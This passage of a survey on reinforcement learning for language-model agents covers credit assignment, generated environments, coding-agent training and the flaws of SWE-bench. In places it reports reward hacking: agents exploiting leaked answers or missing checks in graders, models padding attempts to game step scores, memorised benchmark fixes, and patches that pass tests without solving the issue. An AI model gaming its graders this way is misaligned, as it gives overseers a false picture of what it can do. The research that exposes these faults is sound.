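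One difficulty is that the agent sees only part of the state. It sees the results of a database query but not the whole database, and the files it has opened but not the others. A step that looks bad afterwards may have been the best choice given what the agent could see. Zhang also shows that it may be impossible to tell from the written record which choice was better. Suppose a website has two hidden states, and an agent always succeeds, happening to use the search box in one state and the menu in the other. The search box might work in both states and the menu in only one, or the reverse. The record would be the same either way, so no method that uses only the record can tell which tool deserves more credit.

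Some actions also can't be undone. A researcher can test whether a line in a mathematical proof was a mistake by giving the model the text up to that line and letting it try again. An agent, however, can't take back an email it has sent, and a live web page may have changed since the first attempt. Training software can copy a sandbox of files and restart from the copy, but it can't copy the whole internet.

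The attempts also vary enormously in length. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| AIME and other competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing bugs in code repositories (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
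| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

### One bad query in twenty

Suppose an agent has twenty searches to find out where the engineer of a certain bridge studied. Its first six searches are sensible and turn up his name. On the seventh, it looks for his biography but finds another engineer with the same name. The remaining thirteen searches are well chosen but about the wrong man, so the agent gives the wrong university and scores 0.

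If the agent made eight attempts and two were right, GRPO gives every token of this failed attempt an advantage of −0.58, as shown in the table in the previous section. At 200 tokens per search, the model wrote 4,000 tokens. Only 200 of them, or 5%, belong to the query that led to the wrong answer, but training makes all 4,000 less likely.

The method works because the software compares several attempts. If all eight attempts opened with the same good query, the pushes on it, 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, add up to zero. If the misleading query appeared in three of the failed attempts and in neither of the right ones, the pushes on it add up to −1.73, as intended. But a harmless query that appeared in the same three attempts also gets −1.73. Only further attempts can distinguish the two queries, and the more steps a task has, the more harmless steps end up in failed attempts by chance.

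It is unclear how quickly the signal per action weakens as tasks get longer. Zhang estimates in one passage of his survey that it is about a hundred times weaker in a task with 100 turns, but he later says that no general rule based on length alone holds. In at least one documented failure, agents in the RAGEN experiments that were trained on a single end score began to repeat the same safe actions, which the researchers called an "echo trap".

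### Step scores, critics and branching

Researchers have tried to give the software more information about which steps mattered, and most of their methods come down to three ideas.

**Scoring each step.** A grader can mark down a single bad query directly. This is easiest in mathematics, where the early project Math-Shepherd had a model continue from each step of a solution several times and labelled the step good if enough of the continuations reached the right answer. It is harder for agents because the value of a query depends on the results it returns. Developers often use another language model as the grader. In CriticSearch, for example, a model scores each search afterwards, using the whole attempt and the correct answer. Zhang reports that TARL, which also uses a model to grade each turn, raised the pass rate on a tool-use benchmark by more than 6%.

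Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, tested a coarser version that gives one score for the quality of the whole attempt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with and without adding this score to the usual reward for a correct answer. Adding it raised results from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a test of general research questions, and from 32.0% to 41.0% on xbench, another test of search agents. They then had the grader write a critique, let the agent try again after reading it, and trained on both attempts, which raised results to 43.7% on GAIA and 43.0% on xbench. Most of the gain came from the critiques on GAIA but from the score on xbench, so it is hard to predict what either would do on a new task.

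Step scores also give the model something new to exploit. If training adds up the scores of all the steps, a model can earn a high total by padding an attempt with safe steps around one serious error. A method called PURE instead values a partial solution by the lowest score among the steps still to come, so safe steps can't make up for a serious error.

**Training a critic.** A critic would ideally predict a high score up to the sixth query and a low one after the seventh. With the formula that Search-R1 used, the searches after the mistake would then get an advantage close to zero, since the critic had already predicted failure. Some projects, such as ArCHer, train the critic on whole turns instead of tokens. In ArCHer's experiments, ordinary PPO with a single end score failed to learn useful behaviour over several turns, but the turn-level critic succeeded. AgentPRM, another turn-level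 critic, needed about an eighth as much data as a version that estimated the value of each step by running the agent onwards from it. During training, SWEET-RL gives the critic the correct answer and the rest of the attempt, while the agent gets only the information it would have in use. The weakness of all these methods is that they need an accurate critic, and Search-R1's mixed results show that a critic isn't always worth adding.

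**Branching from intermediate points.** The software can also measure the value of a position directly by rerunning the agent from it. If four of ten reruns succeed from just before the seventh query and none of ten succeed from just after it, the query lowered the estimated chance of success by about 40 percentage points. The thirteen searches that followed could not lower it further. VinePPO uses this method for mathematics and did better than PPO on GSM8K and MATH in its developers' tests. However, ten reruns from each of twenty positions would add 200 partial attempts to every full one, and each rerun needs the environment as it was at that moment. If the software can restore it exactly, branching can settle the question about the website that the written record could not. If it can't, some methods use a language model to simulate how the attempt would have gone, but Zhang warns that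 the result is then only a prediction.

Zhang declines to rank the methods because the papers use different models, tasks and computing budgets. Each result mostly shows that a method beat the baseline its own developers chose. The methods may also prove unnecessary. Researchers once expected progress in mathematics and code to come from scoring each step, but simpler training on final answers prevailed.

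### Learning from an outdated model

In the simplest arrangement, the chips generate a batch of attempts, wait for all of them to finish, and then update the model. If most attempts take ten minutes and one takes three hours, expensive hardware sits idle for most of that time. GRPO makes the waiting worse because it can't score any attempt until the whole group is finished.

Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model on finished attempts while others are still running. But a slow attempt may then start under version 100 of the model and finish when the model is at version 140. The training formulas assume that attempts show how the current model behaves, but this one shows how an older version behaved. Part of the update may therefore go toward correcting a mistake that the current model no longer makes.

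The ratio ρ in the clipped objective partly corrects for this, but the correction becomes unstable if it covers a whole long attempt. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable than before, the ratio for the full text is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Computing the ratio for each token separately avoids such large values but is only approximate. Clipping then limits how much an outdated attempt can change the model, which also limits how much the model can learn from it. SORL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, computes the ratio for each turn instead and weakens updates that look unreliable.

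In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk by the founders of the London company General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor (2026) said that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. They presented no data, and the limit probably varies between setups. Long tasks can exceed it. At the pace of R1-Zero's training, about one update every 69 seconds, eight updates take nine minutes, and an hour-long attempt would finish more than 50 versions behind.

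Taylor and Taylor suggest using a critic here as well. It can predict the final score of an unfinished attempt, so the software can train on the steps so far without waiting for the end, but inaccurate predictions make the training worse.

### Deep research and Lambert's argument

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Given a question, it searches and reads web pages for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. In its announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said it had used "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks".

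Nathan Lambert, a lead author of Tulu 3, doubted in mid-2025 that this meant training on complete reports. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a post on his blog Interconnects, he noted that reinforcement learning for mathematics and code involved 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million. He put deep research at millions of tokens per query. He pointed to a different passage of OpenAI's announcement, where the company said it had trained the model on tasks with a browser and Python, using the same methods as for o1, and that these abilities would help with harder problems. He concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long job, and that prompting it and letting it run for longer then produced its behaviour over long jobs.

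He had two further reasons. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at similar problems, and developers can run fewer attempts when each one takes longer. The quality of a research report is also partly a matter of taste, so a single verifiable score at the end would not capture it well.

Other statements from OpenAI are evidence against part of this. According to OpenAI's *deep research* system card, the training tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended work that a reasoning model graded against a rubric, and the model learned to write comprehensive reports as well as to find specific facts. Isa Fulford, who co-led the product, said in Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* that her team had wondered what would happen if it trained models directly on tasks that people do in their daily lives. In an interview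 with OpenAI's investor, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the team argued for optimising an agent for the whole task its users want done. So the training included complete research tasks, scored on the result, and not just their parts.

None of these statements gives the length of the training attempts, the other half of Lambert's claim. A model could train on research tasks of 20 searches and then make 200 searches in use. Published work has since moved towards Lambert's range, but the longest setting in Zhang's table, which covers research up to July 2026, is 1 million tokens, where that range begins.

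### Context compaction

At that length, the record of an agent's work can also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Taylor and Taylor put the current size at about 1 million tokens. The usual way around this limit is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes the work so far, and the harness restarts it with the summary in place of the full record. An agent with a 1-million-token window and 20,000-token summaries could do a 10-million-token job with about ten summaries.

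When an agent compacts its context, it keeps only what it writes in the summary. If the bridge agent compacts after its tenth search and writes only "the engineer studied in Glasgow", it loses the passages that might have shown it was reading about the wrong man, and every later search builds on that mistake.

Compaction alone fits Lambert's description, since it lets a model that trained on shorter attempts work for much longer. But the model writes the summaries, so developers can train summarizing like any other action. The software splits the attempt at each summary, computes the probability of each token from the text the model could see at the time, and applies the final score to all the pieces. A summary that drops an important fact will tend to appear in failed attempts and become less likely. Taylor and Taylor propose using this method to train the agent's summarizing and its work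 on the task together. They prefer a critic to GRPO for this, partly because a critic can evaluate the situation just after a summary.

Their talk contained no training results, so it shows that people working on the problem consider the approach feasible, but not that it works. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to train agents to work with a constant amount of memory over many turns, and Zhang's survey includes a method that compares attempts starting from the same memory. Both support the idea that a model can learn what to keep in memory, though neither involves training on jobs of 10 million tokens.

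Taylor and Taylor think current models are still weak at very long tasks. In KellyBench, a simulated season of football betting covered later, every model they tested lost money on average. They blame the industry's concentration on coding and other procedural work, and a shortage of realistic long tasks to train on. If they are right, better credit assignment would not be enough without better environments, which are expensive to build.

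## How LongCat-Flash-Thinking was trained across many domains

One way to get more environments is to have software write them. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, generated more than 10,000 of them to train a model it released in January 2026. The model has 560 billion parameters but uses only about 27 billion of them for any one token, and anyone can download it.

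### From a domain description to a task

The pipeline starts from a description of a domain. Suppose the domain is customer service for a food delivery company.

1. The pipeline writes a list of tools, such as *find customer*, *list orders*, *cancel order* and *issue refund*, and designs a database for the tools to read and change.
2. It generates the code. Unit tests check the code, and a debugging agent helps to repair it. More than 95% of the designs became working tools.
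3. It draws a graph of which tool depends on which. *Issue refund* needs an order number from *list orders*, which needs a customer number from *find customer*.

The team built graphs for more than 20 domains, each with over 60 tools.

To make a task, the software picks a chain of connected tools from the graph, say the four above. It fills the database with the records the chain needs, here a customer with an open order. It then writes a request that takes the whole chain to satisfy, a profile of the customer, and a rubric for grading the result (the section on office work covers rubric rewards). Since the software starts from a working chain, every task should have at least one solution. The team checked each rubric several times to make sure it accepted any working chain and rejected incomplete ones.

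An agent with only four tools would have little chance of picking a wrong one, so the software adds others until the environment has at least 20. This can break the environment. For example, if the software adds *redeem points* but no loyalty accounts, the tool will return unpredictable results, and an agent with a sensible plan may fail. The software therefore adds a tool only when everything the tool depends on is already in place, including the records.

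A broken environment can train the model to avoid correct solutions. Suppose two of eight attempts solve a task, but a faulty database causes one of them to be scored as a failure. GRPO then gives that attempt an advantage of −0.38 instead of +1.73, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

### Training with faulty tools

The training ran up to 32,000 environments at once on about 400 machines. Each batch mixed tasks from many domains, but tasks in some domains finished much faster than the rest and would soon have dominated the updates. The team gave slow domains and hard tasks extra attempts to keep the mixture roughly balanced.

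Outside a training environment, tools also sometimes fail or return incomplete answers, and users don't always say clearly what they want. The team added these problems during training, taking care to keep every task solvable, and increased them as the model got better at handling them. The table shows the effect on two tests with simulated users. τ²-Bench covers customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, and VitaBench covers everyday services such as food delivery and travel.

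| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with added faults | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-Bench with added faults | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |

Training with faults did not lower the model's scores on the clean tests and raised them considerably on the faulty ones. The model still scored about 21 points lower on τ²-Bench when its tools malfunctioned.

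The final model did well on tool use compared with the strongest models of the time:

| Test | LongCat | Best other open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 88.2% | 87.4% (GLM-4.7) | 90.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| VitaBench | 29.3% | 24.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 31.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Random Complex Tasks | 35.8% | 32.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 32.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 73.8% (GLM-4.7) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

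The small gaps between scores mean little, because the team corrected 19 faulty cases in the airline part of τ²-Bench, while some of the rivals' figures come from outside reports that may have used the original version. The team also generated the Random Complex Tasks with a process modelled on its own training pipeline, which probably favoured LongCat. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing covered in the next section, LongCat scored lowest of the seven models with a result.

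On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model scored 56.6% without help and 73.1% when the harness had it summarize its work every 80,000 tokens and restarted attempts that ran for too many turns.

### One mixed run or several specialists

*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes how Meituan trained a specialist model for each broad area (science and mathematics, coding, and tool use), fused the specialists into one model, and finished with reinforcement learning on a general mixture. The 2026 model also began as specialists, although the 20-odd tool-use domains shared a training run.

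The team trained the model on different areas in separate runs because mixing areas in one asynchronous run often caused negative transfer, where training on some tasks lowered performance on others. Separate runs also allowed different settings. For example, the 2025 model could use 64,000 tokens of context in science and mathematics training and 48,000 in tool-use training.

One possible cause of negative transfer is gradient interference. A gradient is the small shift in the parameters that would most improve the model on some set of tasks. In a mixed run, the software averages the shifts from all the domains. Suppose two domains call for shifts of equal length at an angle φ to each other. For a small step, the average of the two gives each domain

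$$\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}$$

of the progress it would have made from a step of its own. If the shifts agree, both domains make full progress. If they are at right angles, each makes half, so a mixed run needs as many steps as two separate runs. If the shifts are opposite, they cancel and neither domain improves.

*To Mix or To Merge* compared the two approaches directly. Its researchers took the Qwen3-4B model that had learned from 14 million examples and used GRPO to train five specialists, one each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and tool use. They also trained one model on a mixture of all five domains.

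Training the specialists took about 15,800 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), and merging them took another 1,450. The mixed run took 10,050, or 58.3% of the total for training and merging the specialists. Averaged over nine tests, the mixed model scored 61.2% and the merged one 61.6%. When the researchers cut each of the five specialists to 200 steps, to match the mixed run's 1,000 steps in total, the merged model averaged 57.0%.

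The method of merging also matters. Averaging the specialists' parameters gave 53.7%. A method called TIES, which drops small changes and resolves cases where specialists moved a parameter in opposite directions, gave 61.0% without further training. Distillation gave the best result, 61.6%. In distillation, the merged model writes an answer, the specialist for that domain computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the merged model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

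Interference between the domains was small. Each specialist had changed about 30% of the parameters the researchers examined, and any two specialists' changes overlapped far more than expected by chance. Where they overlapped, the changes pointed in mildly similar directions. This evidence is indirect because the researchers compared finished models instead of the gradients during training, but it fits the lower cost of the mixed run.

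The mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on average, but not on every problem. In the study's table for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, it did better on 12, worse on 9 and the same on 9, although the accompanying text gives these counts as 16, 11 and 3. Most of the gain came from four problems.

The mixed model was clearly worse at one task, judging its own reasoning. The researchers gave each model its own chain of thought, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The distilled model scored 81.0% and the mixed model 58.1%. A developer who wants a model to check its own work has reason to keep the specialist models.

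*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports a similar saving. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training five specialists and distilling them took 5,961 GPU-hours, while a mixed run took 3,042.

Neither study settles the question for a model of LongCat's size, whose attempts are longer and vary much more in length. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that developers of leading models often train specialists first because mixed runs suffer from interference and sparse rewards. The paper also notes that merging parameters often gives disappointing results, and that distillation takes a lot of compute on long tasks because the merged model has to make fresh attempts.

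### Does training in one domain help in another?

*To Mix or To Merge* uses specialist models to show which skills carry over from one domain to another. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems, and BFCL measures whether a model calls tools correctly.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) | BFCL (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0% | 55.9% | 42.7% | 50.1% |
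| Mathematics | 77.7% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 50.3% |
| Coding | 61.6% | 65.0% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Science | 64.7% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-following | 67.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Tool use | 57.6% | 63.0% | 46.1% | 59.1% |
| All five, mixed | 81.2% | 63.2% | 53.6% | 60.7% |

Training in mathematics, coding or science also improved scores in the other two. The mathematics specialist even beat the science specialist on GPQA, perhaps because many of the questions need calculation more than knowledge. But none of the other four domains raised the tool-use score by even one point. The researchers think this is because those domains give the model no practice at calling tools or handling a second turn.

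The mixed model scored slightly higher on tool use than the tool-use specialist. The researchers took this as a sign that other domains help once the model has some tool-use training of its own. That is plausible, but the gain is under two points and comes from a single run of the test.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a wider test of transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and questions about tables. They measured each model on 13 tests across the domains. They also trained on all 18,000 problems in another run.

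Mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any domain, while the other three domains improved mainly after training on their own problems. Transfer was also stronger on easy tests than on hard ones such as the AIME. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills, while skills in the other domains had to be learned.

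This fits the Olmo experiment, in which forcing answers to begin with "Okay" was enough to improve a base model's mathematics. If training on logic puzzles gets a model into the habit of working through a problem, it will get better at mathematics without learning any new mathematics. The simplest version of this explanation is that the model was only learning to follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule that out by training until scores levelled off and repeating the experiment on the larger model, and they found the same pattern.

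The mixed run did as well as or better than single-domain training on most tests, although it saw six times as many problems in total. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection of 92,000 problems scored 45.2 on zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mostly on mathematics, scored 0.5. Broader training can mean weaker results in mathematics, however. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the broadly trained model scored 34.9% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5%.

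The zebra puzzles are also an exception to Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with trained models when they have enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model caught up on the AIME at 64 attempts, but the trained models stayed ahead on the puzzles. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach something new where pre-training taught little.

Training on harder problems can worsen transfer to other domains. When the team trained on mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, the AIME score rose by 5.9 points, but the score on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, fell by 9.2 points. The HumanEval score collapsed partway through the run.

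How much training helps an agent depends heavily on the type of environment. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in five kinds of environment without any imitation stage. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with fixed rules, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5. On WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, a 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 9.8% to 26.0%. The agents were tested in the kinds of environment they trained in, so these gains aren't evidence of transfer. They do suggest that automatically built environments, which have clear rules, may be much easier to learn than the messier settings where people want to use agents.

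Xi and colleagues also found that agents allowed ten turns from the start of training learned quickly before their performance collapsed, while those limited to five turns levelled off early. Raising the limit gradually worked best, which would make sense if credit assignment gets harder as attempts get longer.

### Training with varied harnesses

An agent can also become too used to its harness. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) split a harness into five parts and wrote three versions of each: standing instructions, tools, the way results appear, memory handling, and workflow. In one version of the tools, for example, meaningless codes replace names like "execute_bash", and some extra tools do nothing.

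This gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The team trained on only 18, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together equally often. Two parts with three versions each make nine pairs, so the number of harnesses has to be a multiple of nine. A mathematical bound also requires at least 1 + 5 × 2 = 11, so 18 is the smallest number that works.

The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's results on ClawGym-Bench, a test of general computer tasks. The 243 harnesses did not include the one used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

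| Trained with | Original harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The model trained with one harness scored nearly 12 points lower on the same tasks when the harness changed. Training with 18 harnesses removed almost all of that loss on harnesses built from the same parts. The improvement on Claude Code was only about a third as large, so training on a designed set of harnesses prepares a model for only some of the ways an outside harness may differ.

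In a few cases, training a model with one harness did not improve its scores with another. On a test of professional work in Claude Code, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.8% before training and 5.8% after GRPO with one harness. It scored 14.8% after training with 18 harnesses.

With the same amount of training, using all 243 harnesses gave worse results than using the chosen 18, even though the larger set included the harnesses used in the test.

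### When the scoring is wrong

All of these methods need working environments, and generated ones are often broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), researchers had a language model generate simulated websites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. Agents learned poorly in the unrepaired sites because many of their failures weren't caused by their own actions.

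*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes graders that erred in both directions on tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Some rewarded agents that had found a leaked answer or exploited a missing check, and others rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong or the test required one particular method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 environments drawn at random from a public collection did clearly worse than the paper's own model.

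Checking the tasks is laborious, but some of it can be automated. Cheng and colleagues ran a weak model and a strong model 16 times each on their candidate problems. They threw out any problem that the strong model never solved, since the question or answer was probably faulty. They also threw out any that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, suspecting that the weak model had memorized a wrong answer. After they also removed duplicates and easy problems, 92,000 of the 685,000 candidates remained.

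*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) went further and used an agent to attack the graders. The developers gave the agent a list of known reward hacks, told it to try them, and discarded every task on which it managed to cheat. They still found flaws later. For instance, some tasks required an agent to treat a program as a black box but left the program's file where the agent could open it and take it apart.

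Tasks taken from real software projects have the same problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two widely used sets of bug-fixing tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. In 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted an incorrect patch.

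## Coding agents on SWE-bench and on real projects

AI developers keep training on real software projects despite the faulty tests, because few other kinds of work come with so many ready-made ways to check the result. When programmers fix a bug in a well-run project, they usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Developers can turn each such fix into a training task like the password one. The tests grade each attempt, so nobody has to read it, and the number of attempts depends mainly on computing power.

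Tests also help during an attempt. A coding agent can run the code after every edit and fix its mistakes long before its work is scored, whereas a model working on an AIME problem gets no outside feedback until a program checks its final answer.

### How Kuaishou trained KAT-Coder-V2

*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) describes a coding model that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, finished in March 2026. The team built its training tasks from public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code:

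1. Software picked active projects that test every change automatically, and collected past changes that had also altered the tests.
2. Three agents built a sandbox for each one. The first installed the libraries that the code depends on, the second configured the project, and the third checked that it compiled and that the tests ran.
3. A language model read the change and the discussion around it, and wrote a request that described what the user wanted without giving away how to do it.
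4. The pipeline kept the task only if the repaired code passed every test that had failed before and still passed every test that had worked before.

This produced 30,000 tasks from more than 8,000 projects. The team then expanded this to over 100,000 samples for reinforcement learning, partly by rewriting each request in several ways, from detailed expert instructions to a vague sentence from a hurried user.

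To find hard but solvable tasks, the team had a leading closed model attempt them and check the results. The team discarded tasks that this teacher solved easily and kept those that it solved only after reconsidering or refining its work. The teacher's success shows that a task is possible, but the student may never solve a task that a stronger model barely solved, and it learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. For its search tasks, the team used a rule closer to the one in the DeepSeek section. It sampled eight answers to each question and dropped the question if all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

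The team also had agents attempt the same task in different harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenCode and SWE-agent, so that the model wouldn't depend on one set of tools. The LongCat section covers how well such training transfers.

The update rule is a variant of GRPO that, like SORL in the search section, computes the ratio ρ for each turn. If one turn has become far more probable, the clip stops the update for that turn alone instead of for the whole attempt. The team also says this method improves credit assignment, but that benefit is less clear. The advantage in its formula still comes from comparing whole attempts, so a wasted turn in a successful attempt seems to earn as much credit as a useful one.

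The table compares the finished model with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models at the time. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-rebench-V2 are similar collections of tasks from real projects.

| Test | Harness | KAT-Coder-V2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenClaw | 72.8% | 75.7% |
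| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Code | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | OpenCode | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 (subset) | Claude Code | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 (subset) | OpenCode | 38.7% | 37.3% |

The scores varied more with the harness than with the model. KAT-Coder-V2 scored nearly seven points lower on SWE-bench Verified in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, despite its varied training. Kuaishou measured all the scores itself except two for Opus, which came from Anthropic. The team compared only the finished model with its rivals, so the table doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added to the earlier imitation training, which included more than two million examples of real repairs.

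### SWE-bench

Developers of most coding models report a score on SWE-bench, which researchers released in October 2023. Each task comes from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

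Claude 2, the best model when SWE-bench was released, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented a cleaner set of 500 tasks, selected after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, though part of the difference from Claude 2's score came from the selected tasks being easier.

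In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting the score. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

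The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. One task was to add a feature to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

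These figures cover only the tasks that models struggled with. The faulty tasks come to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only three points above the record. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash output one fix when given little more than the task's ID. This is hard to avoid because developers train models on public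 code, and the tasks and their solutions are public. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, with longer tasks from both public and private projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Agents then inspected each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the full set) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full set was broken.

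The faults included the same overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The human reviewers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of the full set, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best pass rate, 80.3%, is surprisingly high given these counts. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests can't account for that many points under either count, and the model probably also guessed or remembered details that the prompts left out.

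### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A patch that passes even a sound test may not satisfy a project's maintainers, because they also have to read the code and build on it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch as they would in real life, but they were not told whether a person or a model had written it.

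Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR also had them review 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%. The maintainers would thus have rejected around 60% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human patches. After allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR concluded that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

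The 68% comes from a small sample and could easily be wrong by ten points. Even if the true figure were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not solve the issue or had bugs that the tests missed, it broke other code, or it worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that did not really solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

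This is roughly what one would expect from training on tests, because a reward that depends only on tests does not favor code that people like to read. Kuaishou's tasks combine the tests with a reward model that scores several aspects of the work. This may help, but reward models bring back the problems that verifiable rewards were meant to avoid.

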